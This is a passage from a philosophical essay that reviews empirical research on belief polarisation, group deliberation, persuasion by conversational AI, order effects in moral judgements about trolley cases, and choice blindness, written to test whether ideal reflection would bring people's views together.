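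If this effect is real and a theory gives the ideal self unlimited time to think, that time alone might make her views more extreme, even if she learned nothing. However, Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considers an explanation on which the attitude itself need not change. People who have stated a view many times may become more confident of it, and then choose a more extreme point on an ambiguous answer scale because they think it measures how sure they are.

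### A case for polarisation

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, accepted that the 1979 evidence was unconvincing but thought the later tests had failed to find polarisation for two avoidable reasons. Those tests had often used arguments too bland for anyone to bother resisting, and they had often measured attitudes with a single question, which left people who started near the end of the scale little room to become more extreme.

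Taber and Lodge therefore took arguments from real political organisations, such as the National Rifle Association, and measured attitudes before and after with six questions. Their participants were 126 Stony Brook University students in one study and 136 in another. The topics were gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students chose 8 of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each. In a second task, on the other topic, they all read the same four arguments for and four against and rated their strength. The researchers told them repeatedly to be fair.

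The most politically knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side about 70–75% of the time. In the second task, knowledgeable students and those with strong views took 25–50% longer to read arguments they disagreed with. When students in the second study wrote down their thoughts, almost all of those about unwelcome arguments were attempts to discredit them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer scrutinising arguments against their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker.

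To test for polarisation, Taber and Lodge scored attitudes from 0 to 1 and estimated how the distance between two people's attitudes before the task related to the distance afterwards. A slope of 1 means that distances stay the same on average, and a slope above 1 means that they grow. After the rating task on affirmative action, the slope was 1.27 for the most knowledgeable third of students and 1.30 for the third with the strongest views. On gun control, the slopes were 1.15 and 1.21. Students with weak views had slopes of 1.02 on affirmative action and 0.91 on gun control, neither reliably different from 1. Each estimate came from only about 40 students.

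This is much better evidence than self-reported change, and it suggests that such people's responses to argument are not a contraction. The polarisation among the most knowledgeable students is also awkward for full-information theories. Taber and Lodge's explanation is that knowledgeable people can think of more objections to arguments they dislike. If so, an ideal self could think of more than anyone. But the study measured knowledge with a 17-question quiz, including a question about how many votes Congress needs to override a veto. People who do well on it are probably keener on politics as well as better informed, so it is hard to know which made the difference.

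There was also no control group that answered the attitude questions twice without reading arguments in between. If merely stating a view makes it more extreme, answering the questionnaire might have caused some of the widening. Taber and Lodge have a partial answer, since the students who treated the two sides more equally answered the same questions and did not polarise. But those students might also have cared less about the issues, and so had less of a view to strengthen.

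An idealisation procedure would remove some of the bias Taber and Lodge observed, because someone who hears every argument can't choose to read mainly her own side. But she could still spend her extra time finding fault with the other side's arguments.

### Giving different people different evidence

Researchers can measure the effect of a piece of evidence by giving it to randomly chosen people and giving others something else. Guess and Coppock ran three large experiments of this kind and estimated the effects separately for people on each side of the issue.

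The first took place in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Participants saw graphs linking strict gun laws to less gun crime, graphs linking them to more, or no graphs. On a combined measure of several gun policies, the graphs had no detectable effect on anyone. On a single question about stricter laws, the graphs against gun control reduced support among its supporters by about 7 percentage points, which means they moved towards evidence they presumably disliked.

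In the second experiment, participants recruited online watched two short videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video on each side, those who saw two in favour of an increase wanted a higher hourly wage, by $0.60 among initial opponents and $1.40 among initial supporters. Those who saw two videos against an increase wanted a lower wage, by $0.70 among initial opponents and $1.70 among initial supporters. Both opponents and supporters moved in the direction of the arguments, but supporters moved more.

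The third experiment was again about capital punishment and reused the 1979 materials with small updates. An *Errata* corrects the published number of participants to 686, of whom 287 supported capital punishment and 395 opposed it. Each participant read two studies. Some read two that found deterrence, some read two that found the opposite, and some read one of each, as in 1979. The rest read at least one study with an inconclusive result.

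Guess and Coppock first analysed the 118 people who read one study of each kind exactly as Lord and colleagues had done. Supporters again rated the favourable study as more convincing, by 4.1 points, and opponents the unfavourable one, by 2.2. When asked how their views had changed, supporters reported a shift of 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, which is more than the Stanford students had reported. So the original result replicates very well. (One detail replicates less well. These participants already reported little or no movement towards an unwelcome study when they had seen only its result, so it is doubtful that close reading is what separates people.)

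Comparing the groups gives a different result. The table shows the estimated effect of each additional study pointing in one direction on answers to two seven-point questions, after adjusting for participants' earlier answers and other characteristics.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Support for capital punishment, per study finding deterrence | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Support for capital punishment, per study finding the opposite | −0.33 | −0.04 |
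| Belief that it deters, per study finding deterrence | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| Belief that it deters, per study finding the opposite | −0.36 | −0.20 |

The table shows no backlash, since every estimate is in the direction that the evidence would suggest. It also counts against the milder possibility that people give unwelcome evidence less weight. Supporters moved further in response to studies that contradicted them than to those that agreed with them, and opponents did the same on the question about deterrence. This may be partly because people near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle than away from it. In the group that read one study on each side, supporters averaged about 5.9 out of 7 and opponents about 1.8.

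The closest test of the 1979 claim compares people who read one study on each side with people who read two inconclusive studies. If mixed evidence polarised people, it would raise support among supporters and lower it among opponents. Instead, mixed evidence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points in both groups, although only the opponents' change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Its effects on support for capital punishment were also slightly positive in both groups, but too small to distinguish from zero.

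So people who rated the studies in a biased way, and said the studies had driven them apart, still seem to have moved in much the same direction as their opponents in response to evidence. People's reports of how an argument affected them are apparently unreliable. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders of ideal reflection, since people can show biased assimilation and still be moved by the evidence.

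Of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimate across the three experiments, 23 are in the direction of the information and 11 are statistically significant. They calculate that so many effects in that direction would be very unlikely by chance. The estimates come from only three groups of people answering related questions, so this calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern is clear enough without it.

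Guess and Coppock's evidence consists of averages, which can move in the expected direction while some individuals move the other way. They acknowledge this, and they looked for backlash within groups such as people with extreme views or strong party loyalties. They found only a weak effect among people who thought gun control unimportant, and it disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons. But idealising subjectivism concerns what one individual would want after reflection, and these averages would be compatible with Kuhn and Lao's finding that genuine polarisation is infrequent but real.

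In the minimum wage experiment, some mixed evidence did spread opinions out. The standard deviation of the preferred wage was $2.77 among people who watched placebo videos on the details of wage law, and $4.28 among those who watched one particular pair of opposing videos. The other opposing pairs produced much smaller increases. Guess and Coppock note that opinions can spread out when everyone moves in the same direction by different amounts, so a wider spread need not be a sign of backlash. It is still discouraging for anyone who hoped that argument would bring people together.

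Other work supports the main finding. Coppock (2016) analysed 20 survey experiments and found no subgroup whose views moved away from the information it received, and in most cases the effects lasted at least ten days. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2018) corrected factual claims on 52 issues in experiments with more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that made people believe the false claim more strongly. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) concludes that people on opposite sides respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. An argument for immigration, for example, makes both its supporters and its opponents a little more favourable. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, point out that even if polarisation did occur, it would not prove bias, but these experiments suggest there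 may be less polarisation to explain.

Coppock's claim does not cover group cues, such as learning that one's party favours a policy. He suspects that these cues are one main reason why groups disagree in the first place. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) studied both cues and information during the COVID-19 pandemic and reports evidence of backlash as well as parallel persuasion. Cues probably matter for ideal reflection too, even though it is supposed to consist of hearing arguments. People rarely meet an argument without learning who makes it, and a procedure that let them "grow up farther together", in Yudkowsky's phrase, would presumably let them notice who agreed with whom.

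### Deliberating in company

In most of these experiments people read alone, whereas group polarisation arises when like-minded people talk to each other. *Group Influence*, a textbook chapter on social psychology, states as a general principle that discussion often strengthens the inclinations a group's members start with. Unlike the evidence in the 1979 experiment, the arguments they hear are usually not balanced.

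In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed a well-known explanation based on this lack of balance. If five people each know two arguments for a treaty and one against it, they may all know the same objection while no two of them know the same argument in favour. After they talk, each has heard ten arguments for the treaty and one against, so we would expect them to become keener on it. On this persuasive-arguments explanation, pooling a lopsided stock of arguments is enough to shift the group's views, even if nobody is biased or wants the others' approval.

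If this were the whole explanation, group polarisation would be a fairly minor problem for ideal reflection. A person who had heard every argument would have heard the other side's too, and who she heard from first would matter only if the order of the arguments had a lasting effect. The group would also stop polarising when it ran out of new arguments.

Some evidence suggests that new arguments are not the whole explanation. Brauer and colleagues (1995) tested whether group members also become more extreme because they keep repeating their opinions, and found that repetition accounted for at least part of the usual effect. Repetition had more influence when members were told to use each other's arguments than when they were told to avoid doing so. Members who repeat each other's arguments confirm them for each other, which seems to move people even when there is little new to learn. Giving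 someone a list of every argument would not protect her against this, because the effect depends on how often she hears and says the same thing. To exclude the effect, an idealisation procedure would have to specify how many times each argument comes up and who is present.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied group polarisation outside the laboratory in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. Some groups were from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others were from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The people from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Differences within the groups shrank, while the gap between the two cities grew. The same pattern appeared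 in opinions participants gave anonymously, so they were not merely going along with the group in public.

To its members, each Colorado group might have seemed to reach a limit of deliberation. They had talked the issue over, agreed more than before, and presumably felt that the discussion had gone well. But a group thirty times as large, or one that had met for a month, might have kept diverging from its counterpart in the other city as long as the two never met.

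A larger event had the opposite result. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend, called America in One Room, to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. The participants and a control group that did not attend answered the same questions before and after. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Republican and Democratic participants moved closer together on many of the proposals that had most divided the two parties, and came to dislike the other party less.

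The two events differed in several ways that might matter. Colorado's groups were politically uniform, while Fishkin and colleagues mixed people of different parties in each group. They also gave participants balanced briefing materials and let them question competing experts, and trained moderators kept the discussion going and made sure everybody could speak. Fishkin's groups did not have to agree on anything, whereas the Colorado groups tried to reach a shared decision, which gives members a reason to settle their differences in the direction of the majority.

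The persuasive-arguments explanation fits both results, since people in uniform groups heard more from their own side and people in mixed groups heard more from the other. But so many features changed together that the comparison can't show which of them caused the difference. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist John Sides suggests that researchers separate the effects of information from those of deliberation. He mentions an experiment in which deliberation itself appeared to matter.

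Both results pose some difficulty for a theory of ideal reflection. America in One Room was certainly fairer, so it would be natural to call it nearer the ideal. However, its organisers chose the mixture of people, the briefing materials and the experts, and different choices might have led the same people to converge somewhere else. The fact that participants agreed more afterwards does not show that they were approaching an end point that existed before they arrived.

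### Long conversations with AI systems

A person has usually heard only a small fraction of the arguments on any issue, and experimenters rarely have time to present the rest. Conversational AI systems make it easier to present more of them, because they can argue for almost any position and answer each objection as the person raises it.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model argue with about 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants explained their reasons, and the model replied to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. If tailored counterarguments normally provoked backlash, it should have appeared here, where people were defending their own beliefs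 and having their reasons challenged directly.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report a much larger set of experiments on political opinion. The experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade a participant of a position the researchers had chosen. On average, people moved towards that position. Models were more persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

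Each participant in these experiments heard a case for one side only, so the results show that people's views follow the arguments they are given. The results are sometimes taken to show that AI systems could drive people apart, which could happen if different people talked to systems that argued for different sides. People would then diverge because they heard different arguments, not because they responded differently to the same ones. The experiments don't show whether two people who began on opposite sides would diverge if both heard the same full set of arguments from a model.

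The findings raise a different problem for idealisation. A model can move people by supplying many claims, some of them false, so the direction they move in depends on who selects the arguments. Even a procedure that supplied only true claims would have to select from an enormous number of them and decide their order. Yudkowsky's machine would have to make these choices whenever it worked out what someone would think if she knew more.

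### Parallel movement and the gap that remains

Even if Coppock is right that opposed groups move in parallel, they may never agree, as the political scientist Diana Mutz points out in her exchange with other readers of his book. If every argument moves both groups by the same amount, the distance between them never changes. Polarisation would then be less of a threat than it had seemed, but premise 1 would still hold, and the groups' views would always depend on where they started.

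Whether that follows depends partly on how opinion is measured. Suppose one person has confidence 0.5 in a claim and another has 0.1, and each argument in favour triples their odds, as under one rule in the simple model. After one argument they are at 0.75 and 0.25, so the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.5. After four they are at about 0.99 and 0.90, and the gap has shrunk to about 0.09. Throughout, the first person's odds remain nine times the second's. The same responses can therefore look like divergence, convergence or parallel movement, depending on the scale used and when the experimenter measures.

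The example also shows that parallel movement can lead to quite different long-run outcomes. If the surplus of arguments in favour over arguments against keeps growing, both people approach certainty and their starting points stop mattering. If the two kinds of argument keep balancing out, the two people keep returning to 0.5 and 0.1. The limit therefore depends on the whole stock of arguments as well as on how people respond to them, and persuasion experiments test only the response.

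On a factual question, there is some reason to expect most of the available arguments to favour one side. If executions deter murder, good studies should find this more often than not. In the discussion of Coppock's book, Andrew Little observes that the classic results on consensus concern beliefs about facts. It is less obvious why most arguments about a question of values would favour one side, unless the question has a true answer that does not depend on what people would want.

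The capital punishment experiment suggests how far a factual belief can move while the related attitude barely changes. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Support for capital punishment rose by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. The opponents may have been too near the bottom of the scale to show much change. Or many of them may think that the state should not kill people even if doing so prevents murders, in which case no further study of murder rates would change their minds.

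Outside experiments, people also choose what they read, and Little notes that their views could still diverge if they responded in parallel to different information. Sides thinks this leaves a puzzle, because American opinion has moved in parallel on a few issues, such as gay rights and marijuana, but the parties have grown apart on many others. Ideal reflection removes differences in information as a cause of divergence if it really gives everyone the same arguments, but it does not remove the differences people started with.

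All of this evidence comes from short exposures. Guess and Coppock's participants read two studies or watched two videos, Taber and Lodge's students read eight arguments on each task, and even America in One Room lasted only a weekend. When Guess and Coppock followed up at least ten days later, the effects had shrunk but were still there, so people might forget early arguments while considering later ones. If Taber and Lodge's slope of 1.27 applied again after every eight arguments, any gap would grow more than tenfold after ten rounds, which is impossible for most gaps on a scale from 0 to 1. The widening would have to slow or stop at some point, but nobody has followed people for long enough to see where. Parallel movement might not last either, once each group has worked out its standard replies.

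## Order effects and the giving of reasons in moral judgement

Studies of whether executions deter murder give people evidence about a fact. To see how people handle moral reasons, psychologists often use invented dilemmas. They tell participants exactly who will die under each option and ask what someone should do, so nobody is missing a relevant fact. People's answers still depend on which dilemma they read first, even if they are moral philosophers. It is much less clear how long the effect lasts, and a temporary effect would not prevent people's judgements from reaching a stable end point.

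### Two cases in two orders

Much of this work uses the trolley problem, a family of cases that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man. The usual defence of this distinction is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.

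Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities read pairs of cases like these. Of the philosophers who read Push first, 73% gave both cases the same rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. People who start with Push tend to condemn pushing the man and then flipping the switch as well, whereas those who start with Switch tend to approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing.

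The other two groups showed order effects of about the same size. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects with pairs of cases about moral luck (is a drunk driver who kills someone more to blame than one who gets home safely?). They found them too with pairs about acts and omissions (is it worse to snatch a life preserver from a drowning person than to keep one's own?).

This counted against the expertise defence. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains, almost all earlier experiments had used people without philosophical training, so philosophers could reply that trained judgement might be steadier.

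Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raise a different objection. Participants usually rate each case as they come to it, so someone who rates Switch after Push might have learned something from Push. For example, she might have noticed that the person on the side track never agreed to be sacrificed either. Changing her mind for that reason wouldn't be irrational, and an ideal reasoner would do it too. Schwitzgebel doubts that philosophers learned anything new from cases they had taught for years, but a better test would still have participants read all the cases before rating any.

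### Philosophers who stop to think

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and one other case, which was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The last column of the table gives the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

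| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

A rating of 4 meant "neither good nor bad", so the average rating of flipping the switch went from slightly good to slightly bad because of what people had just read. The share who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Since the order was random, at least a fifth of these people would have compared the two cases differently in the other order. The rest might not have been affected.

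Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants, chosen at random, to consider arguments for and against each action and to imagine how they would respond to variants of the case. These participants could not answer until 15 seconds after they had finished reading. They spent about twice as long on each trolley case as the others and were less likely to give both trolley cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54%). But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much, and the experiment was large enough to detect even a fairly small reduction in this effect.

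Reflection also did not reduce framing effects. Participants read versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, and 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

So asking people to think can change their moral judgements without making them less sensitive to order. In another experiment, described by PsyPost, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that participants who thought about reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, though the experimenters did not control which reasons came to mind.

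Familiarity and expertise made no detectable difference either. Among the philosophers, 77% said they knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said their opinions about them were already stable, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Professors specialising in ethics showed a larger order effect than everyone else on the two trolley cases, but the difference was not statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. The share of these professors who rated the two cases the same was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% for everyone else.

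Regina Rini finds it puzzling that philosophers show order effects. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, he would not have to work out his answer again, because he has been defending it for decades. A philosopher who has often discussed the trolley problem should likewise remember what she thinks. Rini suspects that the philosophers who showed order effects had never settled on a view, or had fluctuating intuitions. She doubts that the question about stability would identify them, since professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable.

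Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to believe that order would not sway someone like Thomson, though they have found no evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears. The experiment also did not test ideal reflection, since its reflective participants typically spent about a minute and a half on the first case, enough time to consider an objection but not to work out a moral theory.

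### When order changes a principle

A principle, unlike a verdict about Switch, also applies to cases a person has not yet considered. Suppose someone accepts the doctrine of double effect because she read Switch first. She may later conclude that bombing an arms factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die, is better than killing the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. If she had read Push first and rejected the doctrine, she might have judged the two acts alike. Either way, her new verdicts will seem to confirm the principle that produced them, and by then she may have forgotten the trolley cases. The order in which she happened to read two cases could therefore affect many of her other moral views, much as earlier commitments constrain later ones in List's model.

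At the end of their 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether using one person's death as a means to save several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing that death as a side effect. Everyone had read the same cases by then, which answers the objection about learning. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the trolley cases and the moral luck cases both came in the order that favoured treating the cases in a pair differently, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among people with doctorates who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

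The order of the cases did not affect non-philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not see its connection with cases they had read much earlier. If he is right, the philosophers' skill at connecting principles with cases allowed the effect of order to spread from their verdicts to their principles. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove order effects by making people better reasoners, because someone who is better at bringing her principles into line with her verdicts will do so even when the verdicts depend on the order of the cases.

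But the evidence for this step is much weaker than the evidence about verdicts. Even the 2012 results were uneven. Philosophers' views about acts and omissions did not vary with the order of the relevant cases, while the order of the moral luck cases unexpectedly affected their views about double effect.

In 2015 the order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear. Among philosophers who read Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of the others, a small difference in the opposite direction from the 2012 effect. The margin of error rules out an effect as large as the 16 points found in 2012, at least under the conditions of the new experiment. Unlike in 2012, the disease problems came between the trolley cases and the question about principles, and the moral luck cases were gone. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had only 66 philosophers in conditions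 close to the original ones, too few to settle whether these changes mattered.

Participants' endorsement of a principle could depend on features of a case that the principle treats as irrelevant. In both Push and Drop, someone kills one person as a means of saving five, but he touches the victim only in Push. Yet 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Push, and 50% after reading Drop. For philosophers the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could easily be chance. Physical contact may have made people more opposed to the killing, and so led them to accept a principle that seemed to justify their reaction.

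### Reading reasons and meeting a counterexample

A defender of ideal reflection could object that reflection means weighing reasons, and these participants only read cases. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, tested whether reading reasons changes people's moral decisions. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their chosen option, the other option, or both, and then chose again. Reading only opposing reasons made people more likely to change their decision than reading only supporting ones, but the effects were small. Whichever reasons they read, most people kept their original decision, and they rated reasons for it more highly than reasons against it. Researchers in Iran who used the same three groups also found that few people changed their minds.

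This result suggests that early judgements stick, but it does not show why, because everybody in the experiment decided before reading the reasons. They may have defended their decisions because they had already made them. Or their decisions may have reflected values they would have applied in any case, and they may have already considered the reasons they were given. The result would depend on the order of events only under the first explanation. Researchers could test the two explanations by having some people read the reasons before deciding, then comparing their choices with the final choices of people who decided first.

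People sometimes revise a moral belief quite readily. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, gave participants a dilemma in which almost everyone judges it wrong to take the action that produces the most benefit. This judgement conflicted with a utilitarian principle that the participants otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, they became less committed to the principle, and the change lasted several hours.

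The two results are less opposed than they seem. Stanley and colleagues gave people reasons against a decision, which they could discount, whereas participants in the counterexample experiment supplied the conflicting judgement themselves, so it was harder to dismiss. People may also give up an abstract principle more readily than a verdict they have just reached about a particular case.

The counterexample result gives some support to the idea of a coherent limit, because a later judgement weakened an earlier commitment. Earlier commitments therefore do not always control later judgements. But people might still end up with different principles depending on the route they take. Someone who notices the conflict could keep the principle and abandon the verdict, as some utilitarians do, and her choice might depend on how firmly she had already committed herself to the principle.

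### Defending a position one did not take

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to test whether people who give reasons for a moral view hold it for those reasons. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated general principles, for instance about whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The other 79 rated statements about controversies in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

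The statements were on a clipboard. When participants turned the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board, exposing altered versions underneath. A person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

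Participants corrected 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of those concerning current issues. These figures include corrections by people who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants, who often gave clear arguments for the opposite of what they had said. Some of the missed reversals were on questions they had cared about. The average missed reversal moved their answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and even answers at the very ends of the scale went uncorrected about a third of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice reversals, but politically active people noticed more of those on current issues.

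This phenomenon, known as choice blindness, counts against treating a view as the end point of reflection whenever the person understands it, endorses it and can defend it. Many participants briefly met all three conditions for both a view and its opposite. But they may have trusted what looked like their own handwriting over their memory, which is usually sensible, and then tried to explain the answers they saw.

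Some evidence suggests that the original opinion leaves a trace. In an experiment with political statements in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*) found that people were less confident about the altered answers, even when they did not notice the alteration. Voting intentions did not change, unlike in earlier Swedish work.

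Other results suggest that defending a position can help create a lasting attitude. In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reversed people's answers and then asked for their opinions again, including a week later. Attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more so among people who had given arguments for them. If the same happens after a genuine decision, people who explain why they condemned flipping the switch would find it harder to reconsider, whatever had led them to condemn it.

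### Passing noise or fixed points

Order effects may be noise that averages out with enough reflection, since what someone has just read influences her answer today and something else will influence it tomorrow. Alternatively, an early judgement may become fixed because she remembers it, finds reasons for it and adjusts her other views to fit. Further reflection would then never undo the accidental influence on that first judgement.

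Schwitzgebel worries that a philosopher's opinion about two cases is unstable, and would go one way on one occasion and another way on the next. He does not think that reading the cases in a particular order permanently changes her opinion. The instability is a problem for anyone who wants to base a theory on her present intuitions, but an unstable opinion is nearly the opposite of a fixed point.

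Moral judgements fluctuate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then to judge them again about a week later. People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale. The share that crossed ranged from 8% for a case about transplanting organs to 20% for a case about gas. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Erik Helzer and colleagues. Rehren (2020) found that judgements about such dilemmas were roughly as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. He also found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in response to reasons.

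This fits the noise reading fairly well, but it cannot show that order effects disappear, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave each person the dilemmas in the same order both times. Part of the agreement between the two occasions could therefore have come from the repeated order rather than from the person's settled views.

Whether order effects would persist through long deliberation also depends on their cause. People may want to be consistent with the verdict they have just given, or the earlier case may make them notice a consideration they would have overlooked in the later one. An effect of overlooked considerations should fade for someone who eventually examines every case, but a desire to be consistent could preserve the first verdict indefinitely.

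*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,023 participants, most of whom had no legal training. In one pair of cases, a hospital patient who wants to die and donate his organs seeks permission to kill himself on the premises. He has multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. Across the experiments, answers to one case in a pair were the same whether it came first or second, while answers to the other depended on the order. Sometimes the later answer moved away from the earlier one, which a desire for consistency does not explain. Drawing attention to the relevant information did not produce the effect, so overlooked considerations are not a satisfactory explanation either.

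Courts also show how a passing effect could become permanent without anyone being stubborn. A court may follow an earlier ruling to keep the law predictable, even if it thinks the ruling was wrong. If the order in which cases arrived influenced the earlier ruling, that influence will survive in the rulings that follow it, even though the original judge might have decided differently the next day.

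Michael Otsuka suspects that something similar happened in moral philosophy. Many philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley in a variant where the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Thomson introduced this variant alongside the ordinary trolley case. In a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Otsuka describes giving undergraduates a case like Push and then another looping case, before they had met the ordinary trolley case. Most of those who offered an opinion said that killing the one was impermissible. There was no comparison group, so this is only suggestive. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had briefly checked published papers for a relationship between the order of cases and the conclusions reached, and no strong one had stood out. That isn't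 strong evidence against Otsuka, because philosophers may not present cases in the order in which they first met them.

A direct test would follow the same people over time. Researchers would randomise the order of the cases, ask about the principle, and return weeks later with the cases in reverse order, the main arguments on both sides, and new cases to which the principle applies. The original order should still predict people's answers, including their verdicts on the new cases, if early judgements become fixed points, but not if order effects are noise. Repeating this several times would show whether the difference between the groups was shrinking towards zero or levelling off.

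Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows the effect of a randomised order through later argument. Existing studies have measured only parts of this. Horne and colleagues followed a changed principle for hours, Strandberg and colleagues followed induced attitudes for a week, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated the same dilemmas.

Even if the noise reading is right, averaging does not always produce an opinion. We can average a philosopher's ratings of Switch over both orders and get a number between them. But if she accepts the doctrine of double effect in one order and rejects it in the other, we learn from the average only that she is divided. She would need a further reason to choose, and repeating the same two orders would not give her one.

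It might help to tell people about order effects and let them reconsider. An ideal reasoner with full knowledge of her own psychology could presumably do this for herself. When a reader suggested this experiment, Schwitzgebel thought it could well reduce the effect, but that it might also backfire, because people who learn that they have been inconsistent may try harder to be consistent, perhaps with the verdict they happened to reach first.

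## Divergence without bias: when rational thinkers fail to agree

These experiments do not show whether unbiased people who heard the same arguments would agree. A defender of ideal reflection could accept the results and still expect agreement, arguing that people react to the order of cases, or find fault with unwelcome studies, only because they are biased. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have tested whether removing bias would produce agreement by working out what happens to imaginary reasoners who never misread evidence. Such reasoners do come to agree under certain strict conditions, but it is doubtful that moral questions meet those conditions.

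### What unbiased learners can expect

The usual model of unbiased learning is Bayesian updating. A Bayesian gives every claim a probability. When she gets new evidence, she multiplies her odds on a claim by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose she thinks a claim H is as likely to be true as false (odds of 1 to 1), and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that H is true. The report is four times as likely if H is true (80%) as if it is false (20%), so her odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

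The order in which a Bayesian learns things does not affect their conclusions. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that learning several things one after another is equivalent to learning them all at once. If two Bayesians who learn the same things disagree, they must have started with different probabilities.

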